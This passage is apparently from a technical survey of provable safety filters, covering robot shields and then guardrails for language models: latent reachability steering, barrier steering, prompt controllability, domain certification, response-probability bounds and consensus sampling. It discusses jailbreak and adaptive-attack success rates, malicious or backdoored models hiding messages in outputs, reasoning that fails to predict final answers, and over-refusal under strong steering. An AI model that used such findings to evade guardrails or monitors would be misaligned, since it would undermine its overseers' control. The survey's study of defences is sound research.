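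Bouvier and colleagues instead build the restriction into the learned controller. They force the network's output to be linear, apart from a constant, in a buffer region around the unsafe states. They can then verify that the controller always pushes the robot away from those states by checking the corners of the buffer. The guarantee depends on training producing a controller that passes this check, and on an estimate of how far the robot's dynamics are from linear. The controller needs no separate shield, but it must be checked again after retraining.

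### When the state comes from a camera

It is hard to write down the state of an open bag of sweets, or a formula for when it will spill. Nakamura and colleagues built a *latent safety filter* for such cases. One network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that state will change with each action. A second learns from labelled images which latent states correspond to a failure. A third learns an approximate V by trying actions in simulations generated by the first network.

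The first test used a simple simulated car whose exact value function could be computed. The camera-based controller avoided an obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where the exact controller could avoid it. A controller trained in the same way with access to the true state avoided it from 246, so most of the camera-based controller's 10 failures came from having to learn from images.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A controller that was penalized during training for knocking them over still did so in 36% of 50 attempts. Adding the filter reduced this rate to 20%, and the arm completed the task safely in all the other attempts. Another learned filter reduced the rate to 22%, but at that setting it left the task unfinished in 70% of attempts.

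Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot, using a controller they had deliberately trained on unsafe ways to lift an open bag. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The team states that even a perfectly computed value function would give an assurance only relative to the training data. In practice the function is also approximate, so the filter reduced failures in these tests but has no proved bound on them.

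Scarbro and colleagues keep more of the formal structure. Their simulated robot uses a camera to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway. Its state is one of 15 combinations of position and heading. The vision network returns a set of possible states instead of a single guess. *Conformal prediction*, which uses a ranking argument like the one for filter thresholds, makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is allowed in every state in the set.

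Raising the chosen probability makes the sets larger, so there may be no action that suits every state in the set. In the experiments, the robot was much more likely to get stuck at 99% than at 95%. The robot needs a separate fallback for these cases, such as stopping or alerting a person.

The remaining guarantee covers only the vision network. For a new image from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with at least the chosen probability. The shield changes where the robot goes and which images it sees, so the calibration images may no longer be representative. Even if they are, an error becomes more likely over a long run. If errors were independent and each set had a 95% chance of containing the true state, the chance that every set in a 30-step run contained it would be only 21%. Scarbro and colleagues leave a proof of safety for the whole system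 to future work.

### When sampling replaces an exhaustive search

Whether sampling weakens the safety guarantee depends on what the shield samples. Some shields sample disturbances to check whether the backup controller would work, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Showing with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 simulations without a failure, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, and the shield would have to run these for every check.

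The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) samples plans instead. It predicts the state after the proposed action and tries hundreds of random sequences of further actions. If any sequence avoids a collision and ends in a known safe state, such as standing still, the filter allows the proposed action and stores the sequence. If none does, it takes the next action from the last stored sequence.

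The filter needs to find only one safe plan to show that the system can stay safe after the proposed action. If it misses a safe plan, it intervenes unnecessarily, but the system stays safe. The worst-case guarantee therefore holds even when the filter misses safe plans, provided that the model of the dynamics is exact, there are no disturbances, and the filter found a safe plan at the first step.

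Only the guarantee about unnecessary interventions is probabilistic. If the filter draws 757 plans and intervenes, then almost certainly at most 10% of the plans it could have drawn were safe. This guarantee depends on how the filter draws its plans. In one test, the robot got stuck in front of obstacles when the filter drew mostly one type of route, but reached its goal when the filter drew more varied routes.

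Park and colleagues also tested the filter on simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights. A neural network trained to cross quickly and avoid collisions controlled the cars. They ran 100 test cases for each number of cars. Without the filter, there were collisions in 4 cases with three cars, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter eliminated all of them. With five cars it intervened in 38 cases, more than half of which would have ended without a collision anyway.

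### When disturbances exceed the model

A shield designed for a stated set of disturbances does not guarantee safety under stronger ones. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be *conformant*, meaning that it covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system. Without such a model, they say, provably safe methods do not apply. No car can avoid every collision that another driver might cause, so designers often prove a weaker property, for example that the car never causes a collision itself.

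A buffer can preserve part of the guarantee. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but its shield assumes only 4. At 20 metres per second, the shield keeps the car at least 50 metres from the wall, although it could stop in 40. If an unexpected push moves the car 5 metres closer, it leaves the set the shield enforces but can still stop in time. A push of more than 10 metres could make the crash unavoidable.

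### Robots that take commands from a language model

The safety proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller can even be a language model. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to drive a simulated wheeled robot and a physical model car. For the wheeled robot, the prompt gives the robot's position and heading, its distance to the goal, and laser scanner readings. GPT-4o then outputs speeds and turning rates for the next few steps.

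When an obstacle is near, the shield computes, for each step, a zonotope that should contain every state the robot could reach. It bases these sets on recordings of the robot's earlier movements instead of a hand-written model. If any set touches an obstacle, the shield tries to adjust the plan. If that fails, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends with a stop.

Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses all of them immediately, and that it can always brake to a stop within a known number of steps. It also assumes that noise stays within a stated limit and that the recordings are detailed enough to limit how the robot could behave in situations between the recorded ones. If those limits are wrong, the computed sets may miss places the robot can reach.

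The wheeled robot had no reported collisions in its tests. Each check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan, while limits on access to the language model allowed at most about 1.5 new plans per second. A filter that looked several steps ahead let the robot pass within 0.1 metres of obstacles, compared with 0.5 metres for one that looked only one step ahead. The guarantee covers only collisions, so a language model could misread its instructions and drive the robot into the wrong room without violating it.

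## Can reachability methods be applied inside a language model?

The shield around the robot controlled by GPT-4o checked only where the robot could go, not what happened inside the language model. A chatbot has no position or speed to check, so several research groups have applied reachability analysis to the vectors that a language model computes to produce each token.

### Translating the car into text

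Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, translate the parts of the method roughly like this:

| Car and wall | Language model |
|---|---|
| Position and speed | A *hidden state*, the vector that one layer of the network computes at the latest token |
| One command every 0.1 seconds | One token |
| Distance to the wall | A classifier's score for the text so far |
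| Hitting the wall | Harmful text |
| Braking | Adding a vector to the hidden state |

They use the vector from layer 20 and assume that the model always picks the most probable token, so chance plays no part.

A language model's hidden state is less suitable for reachability analysis than the car's position and speed. The vector at one layer summarizes the text so far, but two texts with nearly the same vector can continue differently.

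Steering is also less direct than braking. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, layer 20 takes input only from the layers below it. Steering at layer 20 can therefore change that layer's vectors at later tokens only by changing which tokens the model generates.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues for reachability because many guardrails judge each token or step separately and may detect an unsafe outcome too late. A car has to look ahead because it can't stop instantly, but a program can stop a chatbot's text before any token. If a filter recognized harmful text perfectly and stopping was always safe, checking one token ahead would be enough to prevent harm. Looking further ahead mainly makes the system more useful, because it can redirect an answer early instead of cutting it off mid-sentence.

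### Predicting offensive text

Karnik and Bansal define the margin as

ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c(y₀, …, y_t)

where z_t is the hidden state and c is the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. The text counts as a failure when ℓ is zero or less. The value of a state is the lowest margin from then until the end of the response:

V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_τ), for τ from t to T

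If the margins at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, V is −0.2 at the first three tokens and 0.1 at the last. A monitor with access to V would raise the alarm at the first token, two tokens before the failure.

Since the monitor can't see the rest of the response, a small neural network learns to predict V from z_t. It trains on responses that the language model gave to prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails. Its target at each token is

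(1 − γ) · ℓ(z_t) + γ · min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}))

When γ is 0.99, this is approximately the lower of the current margin and the next value. A simpler version learns to predict only the final margin, which is 0.1 in the example, so it would miss the failure in the middle.

On Llama2-7b, the main version flagged 98.5% of the offensive responses, but also 25% of the inoffensive ones. The simpler version flagged 96% and 16%, respectively. Without steering, 4% to 14% of this model's responses were offensive, depending on the set of prompts. At those rates, 61% to 86% of the main version's alarms would be false. Some of these false alarms may be for responses that the classifier rated offensive partway through but not at the end, because the test used only the final rating.

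Karnik and Bansal report that the monitor gives 7 to 10 tokens of warning on average. Their table shows the position of the first flag, which averages between the 7th and 12th token depending on the model. That position doesn't show how far away the offensive words were.

### Steering away from it

When the predicted V falls to a threshold, the steering filter tries random vectors up to a set length and adds the one that gives the highest V. Otherwise, it adds nothing. The table gives averages over three sets of prompts for the main version.

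| Model | Offensive without steering | Share of these that steering fixed | Offensive with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 85% | 3.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 9.9% | 73% | 4.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 7.5% | 69% | 3.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 3.9% | 54% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.9% | 67% | 1.7% |

The values in the last column are higher than expected from the others. If steering had fixed 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses without making any inoffensive ones offensive, the overall rate would have fallen to about 0.6%. Some of the difference may arise because the middle column averages five training runs and the others come from one, but steering probably also made some inoffensive responses offensive.

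Some of the steered text makes little sense. In one example, Llama2-7b was about to generate text asking the reader to imagine being a victim of rape. After steering, it generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". For Qwen2-1.5B, the added vectors could be up to 100 units long, although the longest ordinary layer-20 vector measured 80. The value network learned from ordinary vectors, so its predictions after such a large change are extrapolations.

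Karnik and Bansal use the same tweet classifier to define failure and to score the results. One of their three sets of prompts, UltraSafety, contains 3,000 harmful instructions designed to get past safety training. Even without steering, the classifier rated about 96% or more of every model's responses to them inoffensive. This is weak evidence that the responses were harmless, since the classifier could also rate politely worded instructions for making poison as inoffensive. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harm takes many forms besides offensive language.

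### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, learn barrier functions instead of a value function. Each barrier b_k is a neural network that reads a hidden state h. Every barrier should be zero or positive at a safe state, and at least one should be negative at an unsafe state. Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

- for each safe state, the sum over all barriers of max(0, −b_k(h));
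- for each unsafe state, λ · max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε).

The number λ sets the weight on missed unsafe states, and ε sets the required margin below zero. Labels in the training data apply to whole responses, so every token gets the label of its response. The harmless opening words of a harmful answer therefore count as unsafe, which trains the barriers to flag harm before it appears but makes the boundary between safe and unsafe states less precise.

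To enforce several barriers at once, BarrierSteer combines them into one smooth function:

B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln Σ_k exp(−κ · b_k(h))

B is never greater than the smallest barrier b_k, so if B is at least zero, every barrier is too. B is lower than the smallest barrier by at most ln(K)/κ, where K is the number of barriers. With 14 barriers and κ = 100, the difference is at most about 0.026.

The steering step resembles the barrier shield for the car. Let Δ = h_t − h_{t−1} be the change in the hidden state that the model itself produced. If B signals a violation, BarrierSteer finds the vector u closest to Δ that satisfies

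∇B(h_t) · u ≥ −α · B(h_t)

and replaces h_t with h_{t−1} + u. A formula gives u directly, so steering takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-1.5B. An earlier method called SaP, which searches for its correction by trial steps, takes 191.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local model of how hidden states change, this step preserves the barrier condition inside the learned safe set and shrinks violations exponentially outside it. At the strength used in their main experiments, α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that a violation halves about every 69 tokens. BarrierSteer did far better than that in tests, so the theorem probably explains little of its success.

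The table shows results before and after adding BarrierSteer.

| Model | Success of nine standard attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% | 21% → 21% |
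| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 25% → 13% |

The standard attacks tested 80 kinds of harmful request that were absent from training, but they used the same nine attack methods that the barriers were trained on. The adaptive attack was not used in training, and it searches for prompts that work against the defended model, so it is a better test of the worst case. It still succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B, with large differences between training runs.

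Stronger steering makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success from 25% to 3%, but the model then refused 77% of the harmless requests in the test, and its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 56% to 38%. Its performance on maths problems also fell, but that drop has another cause, because it was just as large at a tenth of the usual strength.

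Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, each on a different category of harm. The model gave harmful responses to 22.8% of test prompts without steering, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 combined.

### What a proof about a barrier proves

Even an exact proof that B never falls below zero would guarantee safety only if B correctly identifies unsafe hidden states. The bounds of Wadhwa and colleagues depend on their checking program in the same way. If B is positive at a hidden state that leads to a bomb recipe, the model can give the user the recipe even though the proof is correct.

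An exact value function would likewise prove only how the tweet classifier will label the finished text. Karnik and Bansal's value function, V, also describes what happens without steering, so steering might still prevent the harm they call inevitable when V is zero or less. Unlike the viability kernel, V therefore can't separate the states that steering could rescue from those it couldn't.

An exact V would still support a sound monitor, which could end the text as soon as V reached zero. Steering would also be sound if the filter accepted only pushes that left V positive, since the model could then continue safely on its own. But the actual filter takes the best of its random pushes, even if V stays negative. The learned V is also inexact, since the monitor missed 1.5% of Llama2-7b's offensive responses.

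*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) proves a stronger result about a more idealized model. It treats progress through a transformer's layers as continuous time and steers by pushing the first token's vector, with no limit on the size of the push. Under stated conditions, a toxicity score computed from the last token's vector stays below its threshold by at least a chosen margin. One condition, which would have to be checked for each model, is that pushing the first token's vector can always change this score.

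Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this model and this score, not to a deployed language model. Their model omits separate layers, rounding and random token sampling, and they tested the method only in simulations of a small transformer.

They also show that a guarantee for one score can carry over to another. Their proof requires a smooth score, which many classifiers don't provide. If a smooth substitute's score never differs from the real classifier's by more than η, and the filter keeps the substitute's score within the limit by a margin ε greater than η, the real score stays within the limit by at least ε − η. The same argument would extend the guarantee from the classifier's score to actual harm if the difference between them were bounded for every possible text, but nobody has such a bound.

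### Which outputs can a prompt produce?

Steering would be unnecessary if no prompt could make a model produce harmful text. *What's the Magic Word?* measures how much control a prompt gives. It calls a model *k-ε controllable* on a set of examples if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of them, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the target output. Each example pairs a fixed text from Wikipedia with a single target token. A search program looks for up to ten tokens to put before the text so that the target becomes the model's most probable next token.

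| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | over 97% (three models) |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | at least 85% (three models) |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

Adding four or fewer tokens to the prompt made some of the least probable tokens the most probable. Among the targets the search reached in the last test, the length of prompt needed hardly depended on how improbable the token had been. A low probability is therefore weak protection against someone who can choose the prompt. The shares are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists.

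The paper also proves that some outputs of a single attention layer are unreachable. The layer's output mixes contributions from the fixed text and the user's tokens. If the fixed text alone moves the output away from the target by more than k · γ, no k user tokens can bring it back to the target. γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum length of the token vectors. The theorem doesn't extend to whole models, and it rules out fewer outputs as the user's prompt gets longer.

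*Taming AI Bots* defines controllability as a stronger property than reachability. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. The paper proves that a conversation can be steered to any ending if, with the rest of the context fixed, each choice of one particular token gives a different next output and every possible output results from some choice. Real models break this condition whenever swapping a word for a synonym leaves the next token unchanged. The paper instead assumes that something similar holds between meanings, and uses this assumption to conclude that an adversary could steer a chatbot to any state. It adds that designers could build safeguards into the choice of tokens.

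Such definitions of reachability need a probability threshold when the model picks tokens at random, because every output is then possible. *Taming AI Bots* counts a sentence as *θ-reachable* if its probability is at least θ. *BOReFT* (2026) also uses a confidence level instead of including every possible output.

If a model generates text without randomness, each prompt gives one response, so there can't be more responses than prompts. Most long responses are therefore unreachable from short prompts. For example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in 10⁵⁰ of those responses.

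Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend the count to attackers who can feed in vectors directly. A computer with limited precision can distinguish only finitely many vectors, so m of them can produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs, where r limits the size of the vectors, ε is the precision and d is how many numbers each vector contains. In experiments, the length of text that the attacker could reliably produce grew in proportion to m, as the theory predicts, but 8 to 20 times more slowly than this upper limit allows.

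These results give little protection against harmful text. Almost all long strings of tokens are gibberish, and Meyer and colleagues found that passages from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings. The count also does not show which strings are unreachable. Even if some wordings of a dangerous recipe are unreachable, an attacker can accept any other wording.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling. They divide the outputs into N groups and draw inputs from a chosen distribution. To observe every group that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

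m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. In one experiment, a simulated user asked for stories at different levels of formality and gave feedback for up to five turns. None of three small models could reach every level from a request alone. When the request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90% of starting conversations, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two groups, safe and unsafe. About 3,700 samples would then include at least one from the unsafe group, with 95% confidence, if that group's probability is at least 0.1%. They describe a group missing from the sample as unreachable at the chosen confidence, but the theorem shows only that its probability is below the chosen threshold, here 0.1%, for inputs from the chosen distribution.

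## What worst-case bounds can be proved for the text of a language model?

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort claims and wants its output to be "approve", "reject" or "refer". A program can guarantee this with a token mask like the one that enforces the format rules described earlier. No prompt can then make the model output anything else, however it was trained.

For most uses, nobody can list the permitted texts that exactly, and the available guarantees are weaker. Some apply to every prompt but bound only one text at a time, while others apply to every text but only for one prompt.

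### Masks that follow a grammar

A *grammar* is a finite set of rules that defines which texts are permitted. One rule might define a list as an opening bracket, items separated by commas, and a closing bracket, where an item can itself be a list. The permitted texts form a *formal language*, which can be infinite.

After each token, the mask allows only next tokens that leave a partial text that can still be completed into a permitted text. These partial texts play the same role as the viability kernel, because each is either already a permitted text or has a next token that leads to another of them. Apart from the length limit discussed earlier, the mask therefore excludes every text outside the language, for every prompt.

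A grammar can only express rules about form. It can require a field called "reason" to contain a string, but the string could be a recipe for poison. It can exclude every text that contains the word "cyanide", but a model could still use a synonym, a misspelling or another language. Context-free grammars, the usual kind for programming languages, can require brackets to match but can't require a name to repeat an earlier one if names can be any length.

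A mask also doesn't ensure that the model chooses well among the permitted texts. Suppose a scanned claim is unreadable, and the model gives 98% probability to a sentence saying so, 1.5% to "approve", 0.3% to "reject" and 0.2% to "refer". The mask removes the sentence and scales up the rest, so the model approves the claim with probability 75%.

### Keeping a model to its subject

No grammar defines medical advice, but a second language model can serve as a rough substitute. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable general model L with a small *guide model* G, trained only on text about the permitted subject. Their algorithm, VALID, answers a prompt x as follows:

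- Draw a response y from L, and count its tokens, N.
- Return y if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).
- Otherwise, draw again. After T failed draws, decline to answer.

The guide computes G(y) without the prompt. The number k sets how far the two models' probabilities may differ. With k = 2, L may give each token, on average, up to four times the probability that the guide gives it.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system returns y. For every prompt x,

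M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof has two cases. If L(y|x) is above 2^(kN) · G(y), the test always rejects y, so M(y|x) is zero. Otherwise, each of the at most T draws produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so M(y|x) is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt, so an adversary who writes the prompt can't raise it.

For an off-topic text of ten tokens to which the guide gives a probability of 0.01 per token, with k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is 2²⁰ · 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A prompt that asks L to repeat the text might raise L's probability to 0.9 per token, but the test would then reject the text because 0.9 is 90 times the guide's probability. The text passes only if L gives it at most 0.04 per token on average, or about 10⁻¹⁴ in total, so a successful attack has to make the forbidden text unlikely, as Emde and colleagues point out.

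VALID was tested on medical questions, Shakespeare's plays and news about computing. The medical system used Llama-3-8B with a guide model of 184 million parameters, and its off-topic test texts came from questions and answers on other subjects. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three settings. To get a bound below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic medical test text, the system had to reject 15% of the on-topic ones.

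Stricter limits leave fewer useful answers. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% on a test of medical questions. When an answer also had to pass VALID, the score was 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

Because the guide isn't given the prompt, it can miss answers that are off-topic only in context. In one of Emde and colleagues' examples, a tax adviser's chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a report, but it could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID offers little protection against dangerous medical advice. Emde and colleagues say VALID probably can't align a model and can only stop it from discussing subjects outside its intended domain.

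### One forbidden text or all of them

Someone who wants help with tax fraud will accept any wording of the instructions. If there are 10²⁰ usable wordings and the probability of each is bounded by 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to 10¹⁰, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the chance of getting one of them.

Adding the bound over all forbidden texts of length N gives

M(forbidden|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(forbidden)

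where G(forbidden) is the guide's total probability for those texts. With N = 50, k = 2 and T = 5, the multiplier is about 6·10³⁰. The bound is below 1 only if the guide gives the forbidden texts less than about 2⁻¹⁰² (1.6·10⁻³¹) of its probability.

The guide may well meet this condition, but nobody could show it by sampling, because the rule of three would require about 2·10³¹ samples without a forbidden text. Lowering k to 0.5 relaxes the requirement to about 6·10⁻⁹, but the system would then reject many more on-topic answers. A designer could also mask forbidden texts in the guide, since a text with zero probability under G never passes the test. This would exclude a forbidden text completely, but only if a program can recognize it.

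Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is impractical to compute, so they instead certify that no single text in a test set has a probability above ε. For example, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from the test set per year. At that limit, a single text could appear about 0.3 times a year on average, but a set of 1,000 texts could produce about 315 such responses a year, so the company should divide ε by the number of texts.

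### Every response to one prompt

BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, covers all responses to a single prompt. It explores the tree of possible responses, always choosing the most probable part it has not yet resolved. If that part is an unfinished text, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every next token. If it is a finished response, a fixed checking program passes or fails it. At any time,

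- the lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed;
- the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

The true probability of passing always lies between them, because everything unexplored could still go either way.

In a toy example, the prompt asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. The checker fails any response that contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the location of the password file. After eight runs of the model, three finished responses with a total probability of 0.58 have passed. One response with probability 0.09, which would delete every user's files, has failed. The probability that the model's response passes is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. Later tokens can't remove an "rm" or a "chmod", so the checker could also fail partial texts as soon as either appears, which would lower the upper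 bound to 0.83.

In one experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues asked five models to continue toxic passages, with adversarial instructions added to each prompt. The responses had at most 32 tokens, and a toxicity classifier checked them. They call a prompt "safe" if the response passes with probability at least 0.9, and "risky" otherwise. The table covers 300 prompts per model.

| Model | Average bounds on the probability of passing | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
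|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 to 0.91 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.57 to 0.79 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.03 to 0.32 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.39 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.02 to 0.24 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The gap between the bounds averages more than 0.2 for every model, even though the responses are only a sentence or two long. Bounds this far apart can show that a model is bad at avoiding toxic text, but not that failures are very rare. To prove that a response fails with probability at most one in a million, BEAVER would have to find passing responses that make up 99.9999% of the total probability, which isn't feasible for long answers with many possible wordings.

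Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial text per run can resolve everything above a given probability ε in fewer runs than this search. At each length, fewer than 1/ε partial texts can have a probability above ε, since their probabilities add up to at most 1. The search therefore needs at most N/ε runs for responses of up to N tokens. But many texts with probabilities below ε can together account for a large share of the total probability.

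Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful responses only. They compare the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless answers, and use the difference to steer the search towards harmful ones. They then add up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful responses they find, so the total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the steering is inaccurate. Because it is only a lower bound, it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

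BEAVER can also test whether a model's reasoning predicts its answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may read it to judge whether the answer will be safe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two such models on programming tasks and looked at the cases where the draft code in the reasoning passed a security checker. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer would fail the checker with probability above 10%.

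Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt, so changing even one word requires a new calculation, and there are too many possible prompts to calculate a bound for each. The published bounds also apply only at temperature 1 and up to the length limit.

### Returning what several models would say

Checking programs and classifiers can't catch harm that is invisible in the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, instead compare the probabilities that several models give to the same output. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output y from it, and accepts y with probability

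(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y)

After R rounds without an acceptance, it returns nothing.

Suppose s is 2 and k is 3. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to an output, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.025/0.03, or about 83%. If a malicious model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an output with a hidden message, and the other two each assign it 10⁻¹², the algorithm accepts it with probability of about 3·10⁻¹².

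For any set U of unsafe outputs,

Pr(output in U) ≤ R · (average probability of U under the s safest models)

The proof multiplies the chance of drawing y in one round by the chance of accepting it. The average over all k models cancels, leaving the average of the s lowest probabilities for y. This can't exceed the average probability of y under the s safest models. Adding over all outputs in U and all R rounds gives the bound.

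Unlike VALID's bound, this one covers whole sets of outputs, and its multiplier doesn't grow with the length of the text. If the two safest models each have a one-in-a-billion chance of an unsafe output and R is 20, the algorithm's chance is at most one in 50 million. The bound also doesn't require anyone to define U. But the comparison models read the prompt, so a prompt that makes all of them unsafe defeats the method. Kalai and colleagues say that some jailbreaks work on many current models, and that their method may be more useful against backdoors. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models.

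The algorithm returns nothing with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output. Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. With R = 22, the algorithm then returns nothing at most 10% of the time, but the safety bound is 22 times the risk of the safest models.

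Language models may overlap far less than this, because overlap requires the same words, not just the same meaning. If three models always begin with "Sure", "Certainly" and "Yes" respectively, the algorithm never returns anything, even if all three then give the same safe answer. Small differences also accumulate over long texts. If one model picks the first of two words 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time, they overlap by 0.8 on one word but by only about 0.04 on a sequence of a hundred such choices. Kalai and colleagues suggest that overlap is more likely for short, tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

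The method was tested on pictures rather than text. One of three sources hid a 67-bit number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned one of these pictures, and the share of prompts for which it returned nothing fell from 37% with R = 1 to zero with R = 4. The other two sources were the same model sampled twice, so they overlapped completely, and the low rate is weak evidence of how often the algorithm would return nothing with separately built models.

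The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. Kalai and colleagues prove that one output leaks at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret. With R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits per output, so the bound doesn't rule out a leak of the whole 67-bit number over 29 outputs.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always answers. After R rejections, it returns one of the rejected outputs, chosen by comparing the models' probabilities. This adds a term to the bound:

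(1 − Z)^R · ρ

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. For a fixed R, that is true only if Z is large enough. With Z = 10⁻⁵ and R = 100, the term is 99.9% of ρ, so the variant gives up most of its guarantee in exactly the cases where the original would return nothing.

The paper reports that the variant raised the "safe rate" from 20% to 83% in simulations where unsafe models were a minority. This rate is the share of all runs that return an output from a safe model, so it counts against the original method the 72% of runs in which it returned nothing. An unsafe model produced the output in 8% of runs with the original and 17% with the variant, so the variant is more useful but, by this measure, less safe.

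### Promises of probability one

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim to make responses safe with probability one ("almost surely"). A cost model scores the text as the language model writes it, and a running total tracks how much of a fixed safety budget remains. Once the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty.

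A policy with any chance of exhausting the budget would have an infinite average penalty, so a policy with a finite average penalty stays within the budget with probability one. The argument requires that costs are never negative, since otherwise harmless text later in a response could offset earlier harm. It also requires at least one policy with a finite average penalty, such as a fixed refusal if the cost model gives it a cost of zero.

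Like a proof about a learned barrier, the theorem covers only what the cost model measures, so a harmful text with a cost of zero stays within any budget. The theorem also describes an ideal policy, while the practical system searches a limited number of continuations, and one version relies on a learned estimate of future costs. The practical system's safety rate was 100% with Beaver-7B-v3 but 91% with Alpaca-7B, so the theorem's guarantee of probability one does not apply to it.

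### Promises of a chosen rate

Other methods let the user choose an acceptable failure rate. Kim and colleagues applied their chance-constrained method, described earlier, to text. A small language model writes 16 candidate responses, a classifier estimates which are harmful, and a fixed refusal is the safe default. The estimated risk depends on the classifier's error rates and on how common the user thinks harmful candidates are.

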